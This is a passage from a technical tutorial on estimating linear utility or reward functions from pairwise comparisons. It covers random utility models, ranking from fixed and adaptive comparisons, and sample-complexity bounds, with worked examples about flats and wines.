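# Learning Utility Functions over Continuous Spaces from Pairwise Comparisons

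## What does a pairwise comparison reveal about a utility function?

A utility function gives each option a number, higher for better options. Economists use these functions to describe how people choose. Machine learning researchers, who usually call them "reward functions", use them to specify what a system should aim for. Hardly anyone can write down their own utility function, but most people can say which of two options they prefer, and an analyst can try to infer the function from enough of those answers.

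The difficulty of estimating a utility function from comparisons depends on the options. Given a fixed list of twenty wines, the analyst can estimate a separate score for each wine (the tabular setting). Flats to rent, or possible replies to a question, form a continuum. People will compare only a tiny share of the possible pairs, but the estimate has to cover the options that nobody compared. So the analyst needs an assumption that relates the utility of one option to the utility of another.

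### A linear utility and one error-free answer

The simplest such assumption is that an option matters only through m measurable features, and that the contributions of the features add up. Write φ(x) for the list of features of option x. A linear utility function is then

u(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x),

where the weights w are the unknowns. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study this form under some further conditions: the analyst knows φ, every feature lies between 0 and 1, no weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1. Ruling out negative weights means that more of a feature never makes an option worse, so street noise, for example, has to enter as quietness. The sum is a convention. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of all options as it was, and without some such rule infinitely many weight vectors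 would describe the same preferences. Linearity is also less restrictive than it sounds, because φ may contain curved functions of the raw measurements (the logarithm of the floor area, say) as long as the analyst knows them in advance. Utilities that are not linear in any known features are a harder problem.

For example, a renter might care about floor space, quiet and closeness to work, each scaled from 0 to 1, with true weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). An analyst who does not know the weights asks the renter to choose between two flats.

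| | Floor space | Quiet | Closeness to work | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Flat B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Difference (B minus A) | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.14 |

The bottom row without its last entry is the difference vector Δ. Since u(B) − u(A) = w·Δ, Δ is the only information about the two flats that affects the renter's answer. Here w·Δ = 0.30 − 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.14, which is positive, so a renter who makes no errors picks B.

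The analyst sees that the renter chose B but not that w·Δ is 0.14, so the answer shows only that w·Δ is positive, or 0.6w₁ > 0.4w₂ + 0.2w₃. The equation w·Δ = 0 describes a plane through the origin at right angles to Δ, and the answer places w on one side of it. With three features, the weight vectors that are non-negative and sum to 1 form a triangle whose corners represent renters who care about only one feature. The plane cuts this triangle along a straight line from (0.25, 0, 0.75) on one edge to (0.4, 0.6, 0) on another. The analyst has learned only that w lies in the piece on B's side, which makes up 45 per cent of the triangle's area. Ge and colleagues draw the same picture and use the learning-theory term "version space" for the set of weights that the answers so far have not excluded.

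One comparison leaves many weights possible. A renter with weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has a utility difference of 0.51 between these flats, over three times as large, but gives the same answer. A renter who weights the three features equally is indifferent because each flat's features add up to 1.5, so this renter's weights lie exactly on the line. An error-free answer reveals the sign of w·Δ but not its size, the margin |w·Δ|.

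### Answers with errors

In practice, people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. The psychologist Louis Thurstone started from this observation in his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, where his examples included handwriting specimens and lifted weights. He supposed that each item produces an impression in the observer that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks the item whose impression is higher at that moment.

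In the present notation, the person compares u(x) plus a random error with u(x′) plus another random error. Models of this kind are random utility models. The person prefers x′ when w·Δ + ζ > 0, where ζ is the difference between the two errors. If positive and negative values of ζ are equally likely, then

probability of preferring x′ = F(w·Δ),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of ζ: F(z) is the chance that ζ comes out at z or below. Two options of equal utility give F(0) = 1/2, a coin toss, and the probability moves away from one half as the margin grows.

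Thurstone assumed the errors were Gaussian. If the two options' errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation σ√2, and the probability is Φ(w·Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Khakieconomics' blog tutorial *A simple model of choice* (2019) gives an example with utilities of 3 and 1 and σ = 1, in which the chance of choosing the better option is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

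Thurstone distinguished five cases, the last and simplest of which assumes equal, independent errors. He recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling" and saw how independence might fail. An observer in a generous mood rates both specimens higher, while a fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse than it would alone.

The logistic version has a different origin. R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry proposed in 1952 that each item i has a positive strength πᵢ and that i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). They had rediscovered a model that Ernst Zermelo devised for chess in the 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Put π = exp(u), divide through by the numerator, and the formula becomes

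probability of preferring x′ = 1/(1 + exp(−w·Δ)).

This too is a random utility model. Its errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many independent random quantities, whereas the Gaussian describes their average. Hamilton and colleagues trace this contrast to an argument from psychology, in which Thurstone's model results if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli and Bradley and Terry's results if it is the strongest of them. The logistic form is convenient because odds multiply. If a renter prefers B to A at odds of 3 to 1 and C to B at odds of 2 to 1, the model implies odds of 6 to 1 for C over A. In practice the choice of form seldom matters much, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar.

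For the two flats, w·Δ = 0.14, so the logistic formula gives a probability of 0.535 that the renter picks B, barely better than a coin toss. This is partly because of how the features and weights are scaled. When features lie in [0,1] and weights sum to 1, no margin can exceed 1, so the renter would choose a flat that is perfect on every feature over the worst possible flat only 73 per cent of the time. We can model a more consistent renter by dividing the margin by an error scale s, which is 1 in the plain formula. With s = 0.1, the renter picks B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)) = 0.80. Gaussian errors with the same spread would give 0.78.

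When answers can contain errors, each answer makes some weights more credible and others less, according to how probable each would have made that answer, but it no longer cuts the triangle. With s = 0.1, the probability of answering "B" is 0.80 under the true weights, 0.50 under equal weights, 0.02 for a renter who cares only about quiet, and 0.998 for a renter who cares only about floor space. This one answer therefore fits the renter who cares only about floor space better than it fits the true weights. One time in five, the renter with the true weights will answer "A", which counts as evidence for the wrong side of the line.

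The "errors" can be interpreted in different ways. The background paper for the 2000 Nobel Prize in economics, which Daniel McFadden shared for his work on discrete choice, contrasts two traditions. Psychologists treated choice as inherently random, whereas McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the people and the options. The formulas are identical, but the interpretations have different implications when the analyst asks the same person the same question twice. If the renter's impressions fluctuate, the second answer is a new random draw. If the renter picked A because of a balcony that the analyst never recorded, the answer will be A again, so repeating the question adds no information.

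### What no number of answers can recover

Pairwise comparisons cannot determine the level of a utility function. Adding 10 to the utility of every flat leaves every difference unchanged, so the answers and their probabilities don't change either. For this reason, Thurstone called the origin of his scale arbitrary. A linear utility also needs no constant term, because the constant would cancel out of Δ.

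Pairwise comparisons do not determine the scale of the utility function. If the answers contain no errors, multiplying the utility by any positive number leaves the answers unchanged, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 simply picks one version. If the answers do contain errors, multiplying the utilities and errors by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, whatever the distribution of the errors, as the course notes *Static Discrete Choice Models* explain. The data can fix only the ratio of the utilities to the errors. Suppose the renter picks B over A four times in five. In the logistic model, w·Δ/s = ln 4, or about 1.39. Weights summing to 1 with s = 0.1 fit this, and so do the same weights multiplied by 10 with s = 1. Thurstone used the spread of the errors as his unit of measurement. The Nobel Prize paper describes the limiting case, in which the errors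 shrink towards zero relative to the utilities and the model becomes the textbook consumer who always picks the best option.

Papers handle the scale differently. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) fixes the scale of the logistic errors at s = 1 and lets the weight vector have any length up to a bound, so a renter who answers consistently has large weights. Ge and colleagues fix the sum of the weights and also take the error distribution as given. Fixing one of the two is a harmless convention, but fixing both makes an assumption about how often people err, which could be false. Comparisons alone also cannot show whether one renter cares more than another, because estimated weights twice as large may mean stronger preferences or only more consistent answers.

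### Two goals for the learner

How good an estimate is depends on what it is for. Ranking flats requires the right order, while finding out how much quiet matters requires the right weights. Ge and colleagues treat these as separate goals with separate measures of error.

Prediction error is the share of new pairs, drawn like the old ones, that the learned utility orders differently from the true one. The comparison is with the true utility, not with people's answers, which makes a difference when answers contain errors: at s = 0.1, even an analyst with exactly the right weights would match only 80 per cent of the renter's answers about flats A and B. Estimation error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. (Ge and colleagues define it formally as the square of that distance.)

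Suppose the analyst arrives at (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The estimation error is the square root of 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05², about 0.12, regardless of which pairs come up. The prediction error does depend on the pairs, because the estimate and the truth disagree only about difference vectors that fall in the wedge between their two planes. The angle between those planes is about 10 degrees, so if difference vectors pointed in all directions equally often, the share in the wedge would be 10/180, or one pair in eighteen. If most pairs were like A and B, where both weight vectors favour B comfortably, the share would be far smaller.

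The pairs and the answers are partly random, so any sample may be unrepresentative, and no number of comparisons can guarantee a good estimate. Learning theorists therefore ask for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. When the goal is prediction, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 mean that if many analysts each collected their own n comparisons, at least 99 in 100 of them should end up with a utility function that misorders no more than 5 per cent of new pairs. The sample complexity is a number n that suffices for this. In the definition that Ge and colleagues adopt, the same n has to work for every distribution the pairs might come from, and learning is efficient if n grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features m.

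It also matters who picks the pairs. In passive learning, the pairs come from a distribution the learner does not control, as when a letting site records which of two listings a visitor preferred. In active learning, the learner composes the pairs and may invent flats to ask a more useful question. Ge and colleagues consider language model training closer to active learning, because developers curate the pairs before asking anyone to judge them.

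### Uses, and a gap in the theory

Market research has long used paired comparisons. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, a 2023 paper on fitting the Bradley–Terry model, lists consumer choice among their standard uses, along with chess and dominance among animals. McFadden applied random utility models to urban travel, and later to telephone service and housing for the elderly. He recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone and other psychologists. Ge and colleagues also list recommendation systems and kidney exchange as applications. In kidney exchange, an algorithm that matches donors to patients needs some information about which matches people think should come first.

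Most of the recent attention has gone to reward models, learned utility functions that developers use to train language models. Zhu and colleagues describe the procedure for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Existing models produce several replies to a prompt, a person ranks them, and the developers fit a reward function by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded rankings most probable. For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The features φ come from the language model with its last layer removed. The linear theory applies only approximately, because OpenAI kept training those features while fitting the reward function, whereas Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed to keep the mathematics manageable.

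Ge and colleagues wrote that most work on learning random utility models assumed complete preference information about a fixed set of candidates, and that few authors had considered a space of options in which the observed comparisons are a negligible fraction of the possible ones. In their slides, they contrasted the "fixed set of candidates" in theory with the "infinite space for choices" in reality. They named Zhu and colleagues as the notable exception, who had also remarked that most theoretical work on ranking was tabular.

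The complaint is fair about guarantees but not about the model. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley-Terry model* entry, A. Springall made the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry strengths a linear function of continuous variables in 1973 and worked out how the estimates vary in large samples. McFadden's travel models used features such as time and cost from the start. These earlier results did not give a number of comparisons that suffices for a given ε and δ regardless of how the pairs are distributed.

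## How many comparisons does a fixed list need, and what do features change?

Suppose an analyst wants one person's complete ranking of twenty wines, gets only error-free answers, and knows nothing that relates one wine to another. The wines could stand in 20! different orders. A comparison has two possible answers, so n comparisons can produce at most 2ⁿ different records, and the analyst cannot tell apart two orders that produce the same record. For a list of N items this means 2ⁿ ≥ N!, or

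n ≥ log₂(N!).

For twenty wines the bound is 62 comparisons, out of 190 possible pairs. For 1,000 items it is 8,530, out of 499,500.

Ordinary sorting comes close to this. The analyst adds the wines to the ranking one at a time, comparing each new wine with the middle one, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Twenty wines take at most 69 comparisons this way, and 1,000 items take at most 8,977.

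Sorting needs so few comparisons only because earlier answers guide the choice of the next pair. Two neighbours in the true ranking could swap places without changing the answer to any other comparison, so only a direct comparison can put them in order. A random sample of pairs therefore fixes the ranking only if it includes all N − 1 neighbouring pairs. With 1,000 items, the analyst must ask about all but roughly 350 of the 499,500 pairs to have an even chance of including them all.

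### Scores from answers with errors

When answers contain errors, the usual approach gives every item its own score in a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model with error scale s. This is a linear utility with N features, where feature i is 1 for item i and 0 for every other item. The weights are the scores, and each difference vector Δ has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere.

The scores an analyst can estimate depend on the comparison graph, which has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. If the graph has two separate parts, adding 5 to every score in one part doesn't change the difference between any two compared items. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that the analyst then can't rank an item in one part against an item in the other, however much data there is.

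Connected graphs also differ in how well they pin the scores down. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, capture the difference with the graph's Laplacian matrix L, the average of ΔΔᵀ over the n comparisons. (It is the tabular case of the difference covariance Σ, which matters later for weights on features.) Suppose the analyst compares four wines in a chain, A with B, B with C and C with D, equally often. Then L is

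| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

Each diagonal entry is the share of comparisons that involve the wine, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share that pit the two wines against each other. If v lists the errors in the four estimated scores, then

vᵀLv = ⅓[(v_A − v_B)² + (v_B − v_C)² + (v_C − v_D)²],

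which is the average squared error in the differences that the analyst tested. Equal errors in all four scores make it zero, and this is harmless because comparisons never fix the level of a utility function. Among the remaining error patterns of length 1, the smallest value of vᵀLv is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, written λ₂. For the chain it is about 0.20, and the pattern that attains it is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), a gradual tilt from one end to the other. The comparisons detect this pattern worst because each of them sees only a small step of it.

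| Pairs compared, equally often | Eigenvalues of L | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| A–B, B–C, C–D (chain) | 0, 0.20, 0.67, 1.14 | 0.20 |
| A–B, A–C, A–D (star) | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 1.33 | 0.33 |
| All six pairs | 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 |

Shah and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected squared error of at most a constant times s²N/(λ₂n). They also prove that, for any choice of pairs fixed in advance, no method can guarantee an error below a smaller constant times s²N²/n. Comparing all pairs equally often gives λ₂ = 2/(N − 1), so that design is optimal up to a constant factor. The squared error is summed over all N scores, so keeping the typical error of a single score fixed requires n to grow in proportion to N, which means a fixed number of comparisons per item.

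The graph matters much less for predicting answers about pairs like those already compared. Shah and colleagues show that the expected value of vᵀLv is of order s²N/n for every connected graph. A chain of comparisons leaves the analyst unsure how the first wine compares with the last, but the pairs to be predicted here are neighbours in the chain.

The constants in these bounds depend on how large the scores can be relative to s, and Shah and colleagues assume a known limit. Without one, no finite guarantee exists. For example, if a wine wins all its comparisons, raising its score always makes the record more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. A maximum exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Bong and Rinaldo recall this condition, which goes back to Zermelo and to a 1957 paper by Ford, and show how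 to tell before seeing any data whether it is likely to hold. They weight each line of the graph by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one of the two items wins, so lopsided pairs count for little. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of the reweighted Laplacian is at least 2 ln(N)/n, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√N, about 6 per cent for 1,000 items.

Shah and colleagues find that the error shrinks at the same rate, up to constant factors, whether people give numerical ratings or comparisons, even though a comparison yields at most one bit and a rating can yield more. The choice between them therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

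### What adaptive choice gains on a fixed list

All these bounds apply to pairs fixed in advance. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) lets the analyst choose pairs as the answers arrive. It scores each item by τ, its chance of beating a randomly chosen other item. Each round, the analyst compares every undecided item with a random opponent, updates a confidence interval for its τ, and removes it from the undecided set once the interval shows where it belongs in the ranking.

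Finding the best k of N items by comparing random pairs and counting wins takes about N log N/(τₖ − τₖ₊₁)² comparisons, because every item gets as many comparisons as the hardest decision requires. Choosing pairs adaptively takes, up to logarithms, the sum over all items of 1 divided by the squared gap between the item and the cut-off, so an item far from the cut-off needs few comparisons. If neighbouring values of τ lie about 1/N apart, random pairs take on the order of N³ comparisons and adaptive choice takes N², ignoring logarithms. If the best k items all tie with one another and so do the rest, every item is equally hard to place and adaptive choice gains almost nothing.

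Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a procedure for models in which each item has a utility. As the permitted probability of error δ goes to zero, its expected number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum, including the constant factor. Any set of utilities with a different top k must reverse the order of at least one boundary pair, meaning an item in the true top k and an item outside it. The best way to divide up the comparisons is therefore the solution to a game in which one player allocates comparisons to pairs and the opponent picks the boundary pair whose order this allocation leaves most uncertain. The procedure learns this solution while it collects answers.

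At ordinary values of δ, the advantage is less certain. In simulations with δ = 0.01, the procedure beat earlier methods when the utilities lay in a fixed range. When the utilities were equally spaced, so that their range grew with the list, an older method called SEEKS overtook it on long lists. Goldberger and Rudi trace this to their stopping rule, which requires more evidence than necessary when the utilities are widely spread.

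With both methods, the number of comparisons still depends on N, the length of the list. In Heckel and colleagues' sum, every term is at least 1 because no gap between two probabilities exceeds 1, so the sum is at least N.

Heckel and colleagues also found that knowing the answers follow a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model saves at most a logarithmic factor in comparisons if all the choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Such a model still has N unrelated scores to estimate, which makes the small saving less surprising. Near-certain answers are an exception, since sorting then needs only about N log N comparisons, while their method needs about N² log N. Relying on the model is also risky. When they replaced a fraction of the probabilities in a ten-item Bradley–Terry model with random numbers, two algorithms designed for such models began to fail often.

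### Why a connected graph may not be enough

The Bradley–Terry model matters far more when the analyst cannot choose the pairs. Suppose people compare wine A with B, C and D but never compare those three with one another. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time, C 70 per cent and D 80 per cent, the model converts these rates into utility differences, which place B above C and C above D.

Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, study estimation under the weaker assumption of strong stochastic transitivity. It requires only that when i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as it beats j. This allows the better wine to win every comparison with the same probability, say 80 per cent, however close the two wines are. If the list compares the best wine, A, with B, C and D but never compares those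 three with each other, A beats each of them equally often, and any order of the three fits the data equally well, even after a million answers.

In general, if nobody has compared any of the top-ranked items with one another, reversing their order changes none of the observed probabilities. Pananjady and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the average squared error in the estimated choice probabilities. If the largest set of items with no comparisons between them has α items, the worst-case error is at least α(α − 1)/(4N²). For a long list compared in a star, this bound approaches 1/4, and an analyst with no data could guarantee an error no larger than that by estimating every probability as one half. For a long chain of comparisons, the bound is still about 1/16.

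The error can be smaller if the analyst assigns items to places in the graph at random. Pananjady and colleagues show that it then depends on how many comparisons each item takes part in. Even a disconnected graph can work. If the analyst randomly splits a list into halves and compares all pairs within each half, how often an item wins in its half indicates fairly well where it ranks in the whole list, and the error falls in proportion to 1/√N. Stars and chains still give large errors under random assignment, because most of their items are compared with only one or two others.

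### Items that nobody compared

If a new wine is added to the list and nobody has compared it with any other, it is a separate part of the comparison graph, so λ₂ = 0 and every score for it fits the data equally well. This is true even if a million people have compared all the other wines, because a table of scores for those wines contains no information about the new one.

If utility is a function of features, an analyst who has estimated the renter's three weights can calculate the utility of a flat that came onto the market this morning. The analyst can also rank flats in disconnected parts of the comparison graph. Suppose two letting agencies each ask clients to compare only that agency's flats. Separate scores for each flat would leave the two catalogues with no common scale, but with features, comparisons at one agency help estimate weights that also apply to the other's flats.

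The number of unknowns is now m, the number of features, however many flats the agencies list. But this approach assumes that the features capture whatever affects the choice. A table of scores doesn't need that assumption, and with enough comparisons it will reflect a flat's charm even if no feature records it.

### How many rankings a few dimensions allow

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how much known features can reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank N items exactly. In their model, each item has a known location in a space of d dimensions, such as a wine's sweetness and acidity. The person has an ideal point r, unknown to the analyst, and always prefers the item closer to it. Psychologists have used this ideal-point model since the 1960s. The model allows a wine to be too sweet, which a utility linear in sweetness cannot.

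The model is nevertheless a linear utility in disguise. Preferring the closer item means maximising

−‖x − r‖² = 2r·x − ‖x‖² − ‖r‖²,

and the last term is the same for every item, so it cancels in a comparison. What remains is linear in d + 1 known features, namely the d coordinates and the squared length ‖x‖². Ordinary linear utilities are also a limiting case: if the ideal point lies very far away in the direction of w, the person ranks the items by w·x.

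The points equally far from two items form a plane halfway between them (a line if d = 2, a single point if d = 1), and comparing the two items shows which side of it the ideal point is on. The N(N − 1)/2 planes, one for each pair, cut the space into cells. Everyone whose ideal point lies in the same cell gives the same answers, so each cell corresponds to one ranking, and many rankings have no cell. With three wines that differ only in sweetness, the three midpoints divide the line into four segments, so only four of the six rankings can occur, and the two that put the wine of middle sweetness last cannot.

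To count the cells, Jamieson and Nowak use a recursion from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Adding the Nth item creates N − 1 new planes, one for each earlier item. The existing planes divide each new one into Q(N − 1, d − 1) pieces, where Q(N, d) stands for the number of rankings of N items in d dimensions, and every piece splits an existing cell in two. Hence

Q(N, d) = Q(N − 1, d) + (N − 1)·Q(N − 1, d − 1).

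Four items in a plane can have 18 of the 24 conceivable orders. For long lists, the number of possible rankings of N items in d dimensions, Q(N, d), is close to N²ᵈ/(2ᵈ d!), which is roughly the number of ways to pick d planes out of N²/2. Each answer yields at most one bit, so finding the ranking takes at least log₂ Q(N, d) comparisons.

| Assumption about the ranking | Bits for 1,000 items | Bits for 2,000 items |
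|---|---|---|
| Any order possible | 8,530 | 19,053 |
| Ideal point in 10 dimensions | 168 | 188 |
| Ideal point in 3 dimensions | 55 | 61 |
| Ideal point on a line | 19 | 21 |

Doubling the list adds more than 10,000 bits to the information needed to specify an arbitrary ranking, but only 2d bits if the ranking comes from an ideal point in d dimensions. In the ideal-point case, the total grows in proportion to d but only logarithmically with the length of the list.

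### Asking only what earlier answers leave open

On a line, the analyst can reach the lower bound by repeatedly comparing the two items whose midpoint is the median of the remaining midpoints, so 19 questions rank 1,000 wines. In more dimensions, Jamieson and Nowak have the analyst take the items in random order and go through each new item's comparisons with the earlier ones. The analyst infers the answer to a comparison if it is the same for every ideal point consistent with the answers so far, and asks the question otherwise.

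This saves most of the questions because the cell that contains the ideal point shrinks quickly. After j items there are about j²ᵈ/(2ᵈ d!) cells. The plane between the new item and an earlier one has only d − 1 dimensions, so it passes through far fewer of them, about j²⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾/(2ᵈ⁻¹(d − 1)!). The ratio of the second count to the first is 2d/j². If all possible rankings are equally likely, the plane cuts the cell containing the ideal point with probability about 2ad/j², where a is a constant, and only then must the question be asked. The new item has j such comparisons, so it needs about 2ad/j questions on average, and summing over the list gives a total proportional to d log N.

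In ten dimensions, the last of 1,000 items would need about 0.02a questions. If a is near 1, the analyst can place most of the last items without asking a question. Jamieson and Nowak tested the rule on 100 simulated items in up to 100 dimensions, and it never needed more than twice as many questions as the lower bound. If the same ratio held for 1,000 items in ten dimensions, the analyst would need at most 336 questions.

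The guarantee is an average over rankings, and some rankings take many more questions. Crossing from one cell to the next swaps a single pair of neighbours in the ranking, so the analyst has to ask about every pair whose plane borders the true cell. Jamieson and Nowak place N items along a parabola in two dimensions and find a cell with N − 1 sides. A person whose ideal point lies there has to answer at least N − 1 questions, or 999 for 1,000 items, even though two numbers describe that person's tastes completely. Jamieson and Nowak consider such arrangements atypical. Their average-case result still holds if some rankings are more likely than others, as long as none is more than c times as likely as under equal odds, but the average number of questions can then grow by up to a factor of c.

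Wrong answers increase the number of comparisons needed, by an amount that depends on the kind of error. If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, the analyst can repeat every question and take the majority answer, which brings the average total to order d·log²(N/δ)/(1 − 2p)². But one person may give the same wrong answer every time. Two rankings that differ in one pair then can't be reliably told apart, so the exact ranking can't be reliably recovered. For this case, Jamieson and Nowak ask about other items that probably rank between the two in question, and recover an approximate ranking. Both methods assume that p is the same for every pair. In a random utility model, however, p approaches one half as two options become equally good, and the questions still open late in the procedure tend to compare such options.

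Jamieson and Nowak also tested the approximate version on human judgements of how similar 100 sonar sounds are, ranking the other sounds by their similarity to each one in turn. With locations in two dimensions, the procedure used 14.5 per cent of the comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with 31 per cent of the human judgements. Rankings computed directly from the locations, with each sound as its own ideal point, disagreed with 23 per cent. Choosing different questions would not be expected to remove that part of the error, because it comes from describing each sound with only two numbers. The test also somewhat favoured the procedure, because they had derived the locations from the same similarity data.

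### Random pairs and the exact ranking

Jamieson and Nowak show that a random sample of pairs is unlikely to determine the ranking unless it includes most of them. At least d planes border the cell that contains the ideal point, and each plane corresponds to one pair. If the sample lacks that pair, the ranking on the other side of the plane fits all the answers equally well. The sample must therefore include at least d particular pairs. If it contains a share f of all pairs, the chance that it includes those d is at most about fᵈ.

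For a list of 1,000, features reduce the number of indispensable pairs from 999 to perhaps ten, but a random sample is unlikely to contain all ten unless it contains nearly every pair. With ten dimensions and half of all the pairs, the chance is at most 1 in 1,024. For an even chance, the analyst needs a fraction f = 0.93 of the pairs, or about 466,000 of 499,500.

This obstacle exists only because the goal is an exact ranking. An analyst who misses one of the ten pairs may put two neighbouring items in the wrong order but get the other 499,499 pairs right, which is a nearly perfect result if measured by prediction error.

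The same paper also shows that a small share of the comparisons can give an approximately correct ranking. Suppose the analyst picks j of the N items at random and learns their correct order. The analyst then adopts any ranking of the full list that agrees with this order and that some ideal point could produce. If all possible rankings are equally likely, the expected share of misordered pairs is at most about 2ad/j², again because a pair can be wrong only if its plane cuts the cell that the known answers leave. With j = 100 and d = 10, the share is 0.2 per cent times a. The analyst can learn the order of the 100 items by asking about all 4,950 pairs among them, which is one per cent of the pairs on a list of 1,000, and can choose all the questions in advance.

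Since j items have about j²/2 pairs, the expected share of errors after n comparisons is about ad/n. This share does not depend on the length of the list, so the same 4,950 answers would be enough for a list of a million items. A continuous space of options has no exact ranking to complete, so prediction error is the natural standard there.

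## How many comparisons are needed to predict new answers?

Suppose a rental site chooses which pairs of flats to show a renter, and the renter always picks the flat with the higher utility. An analyst wants to predict which flat the renter will pick in new pairs of the same kind.

### A plane that separates the answers

We can treat each pair as a single point, its difference vector Δ, in a space with one dimension per feature. The renter's answer labels the point plus if w·Δ is positive, meaning the renter prefers the second flat, and minus if it is negative. The points with w·Δ = 0 form a plane through the origin that separates the plus points from the minus points, and each side of the plane is a halfspace.

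Prediction error is the chance that a new Δ falls in the wedge between the true plane and the estimated one. Learning theorists measure the error of an estimated halfspace the same way, so any guarantee for learning halfspaces through the origin also holds for predicting error-free comparisons. Ge and colleagues use this reduction alone to prove their Theorem 1, that linear utility functions are efficiently learnable for prediction when answers contain no errors. Standard methods apply directly, such as a linear program that finds non-negative weights that sum to 1 and agree with every recorded answer.

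### The count for error-free answers

A weight vector with prediction error above ε disagrees with each comparison with probability above ε, so it agrees with all n comparisons with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If the analyst had only K candidate vectors, the chance that any vector with error above ε agreed with all n comparisons would be at most K·e^(−εn). This bound falls to δ when n = (ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε.

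There are infinitely many weight vectors, but n comparisons can sort them into only a limited number of groups. With three features, each comparison draws a line across the triangle of possible weights, and n lines cut it into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. All weights in one piece give the same n answers. Three comparisons can therefore produce at most 7 of the 8 conceivable records, and 100 comparisons at most 5,051 of 2¹⁰⁰. With m features the number of pieces grows roughly like nᵐ⁻¹, so its logarithm, which takes the place of ln K, grows only like m·ln n. The resulting bound, which Blumer and three co-authors published in 1989, is of order

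(m·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

Ge and colleagues cite that 1989 paper for a slightly better bound, of order

(m + log(1/δ))/ε.

The better bound is correct, but its proof is more recent. Steve Hanneke removed the factor log(1/ε) in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) by taking a majority vote among many estimated halfspaces. Such a vote can favour flat A over B, B over C and C over A, so the predictions may not come from any utility function. In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020), Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues proved that a single weight vector is enough, because the support vector machine, which picks the separating plane farthest from its nearest labelled point, achieves the better bound.

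For ten features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the better formula gives (10 + 4.6)/0.05, or 292 comparisons, and the older one gives 691. Both formulas leave out a constant factor. In a standard version of the older proof, the chance that some weight vector fits all n answers and still has prediction error above ε is at most 2P·2^(−εn/2), where P is the largest number of pieces that 2n comparisons can divide the space of weight vectors into. That chance drops below 1 per cent at about n = 4,300.

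The average error is much easier to bound, using an argument that goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s. Suppose the analyst fits a support vector machine to n + 1 comparisons. At most m of them determine the plane, where m is the number of features. Leaving out any other comparison does not change the plane, so it still predicts the omitted answer correctly. Since each comparison is equally likely to come last, a machine fitted to the first n mispredicts the next answer with probability at most m/(n + 1). With ten features, 199 comparisons keep the average error to at most 5 per cent, whatever the distribution of the pairs.

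The dependence on m is unavoidable. Suppose 28 per cent of the pairs are of nine equally common kinds, each of which trades a different feature against the tenth, while in the rest, one flat is better in every respect. A renter's answer to one kind does not help predict the answers to the others, so the analyst can only guess the answers to kinds that have not come up. Whatever method the analyst uses, the average prediction error for some renters is still just over 5 per cent after 32 comparisons. In the worst case, then, reducing the average error to 5 per cent takes between 33 and 199 comparisons.

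### Errors and near-ties

Now let the renter's answers contain errors, as in a random utility model. The chance of a wrong answer is

η(Δ) = F(−|w·Δ|),

which approaches one half as the two utilities approach each other, provided that F is continuous at zero. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both meet this condition. Theorem 2 of Ge and colleagues states that linear utility functions are then no longer efficiently learnable for prediction.

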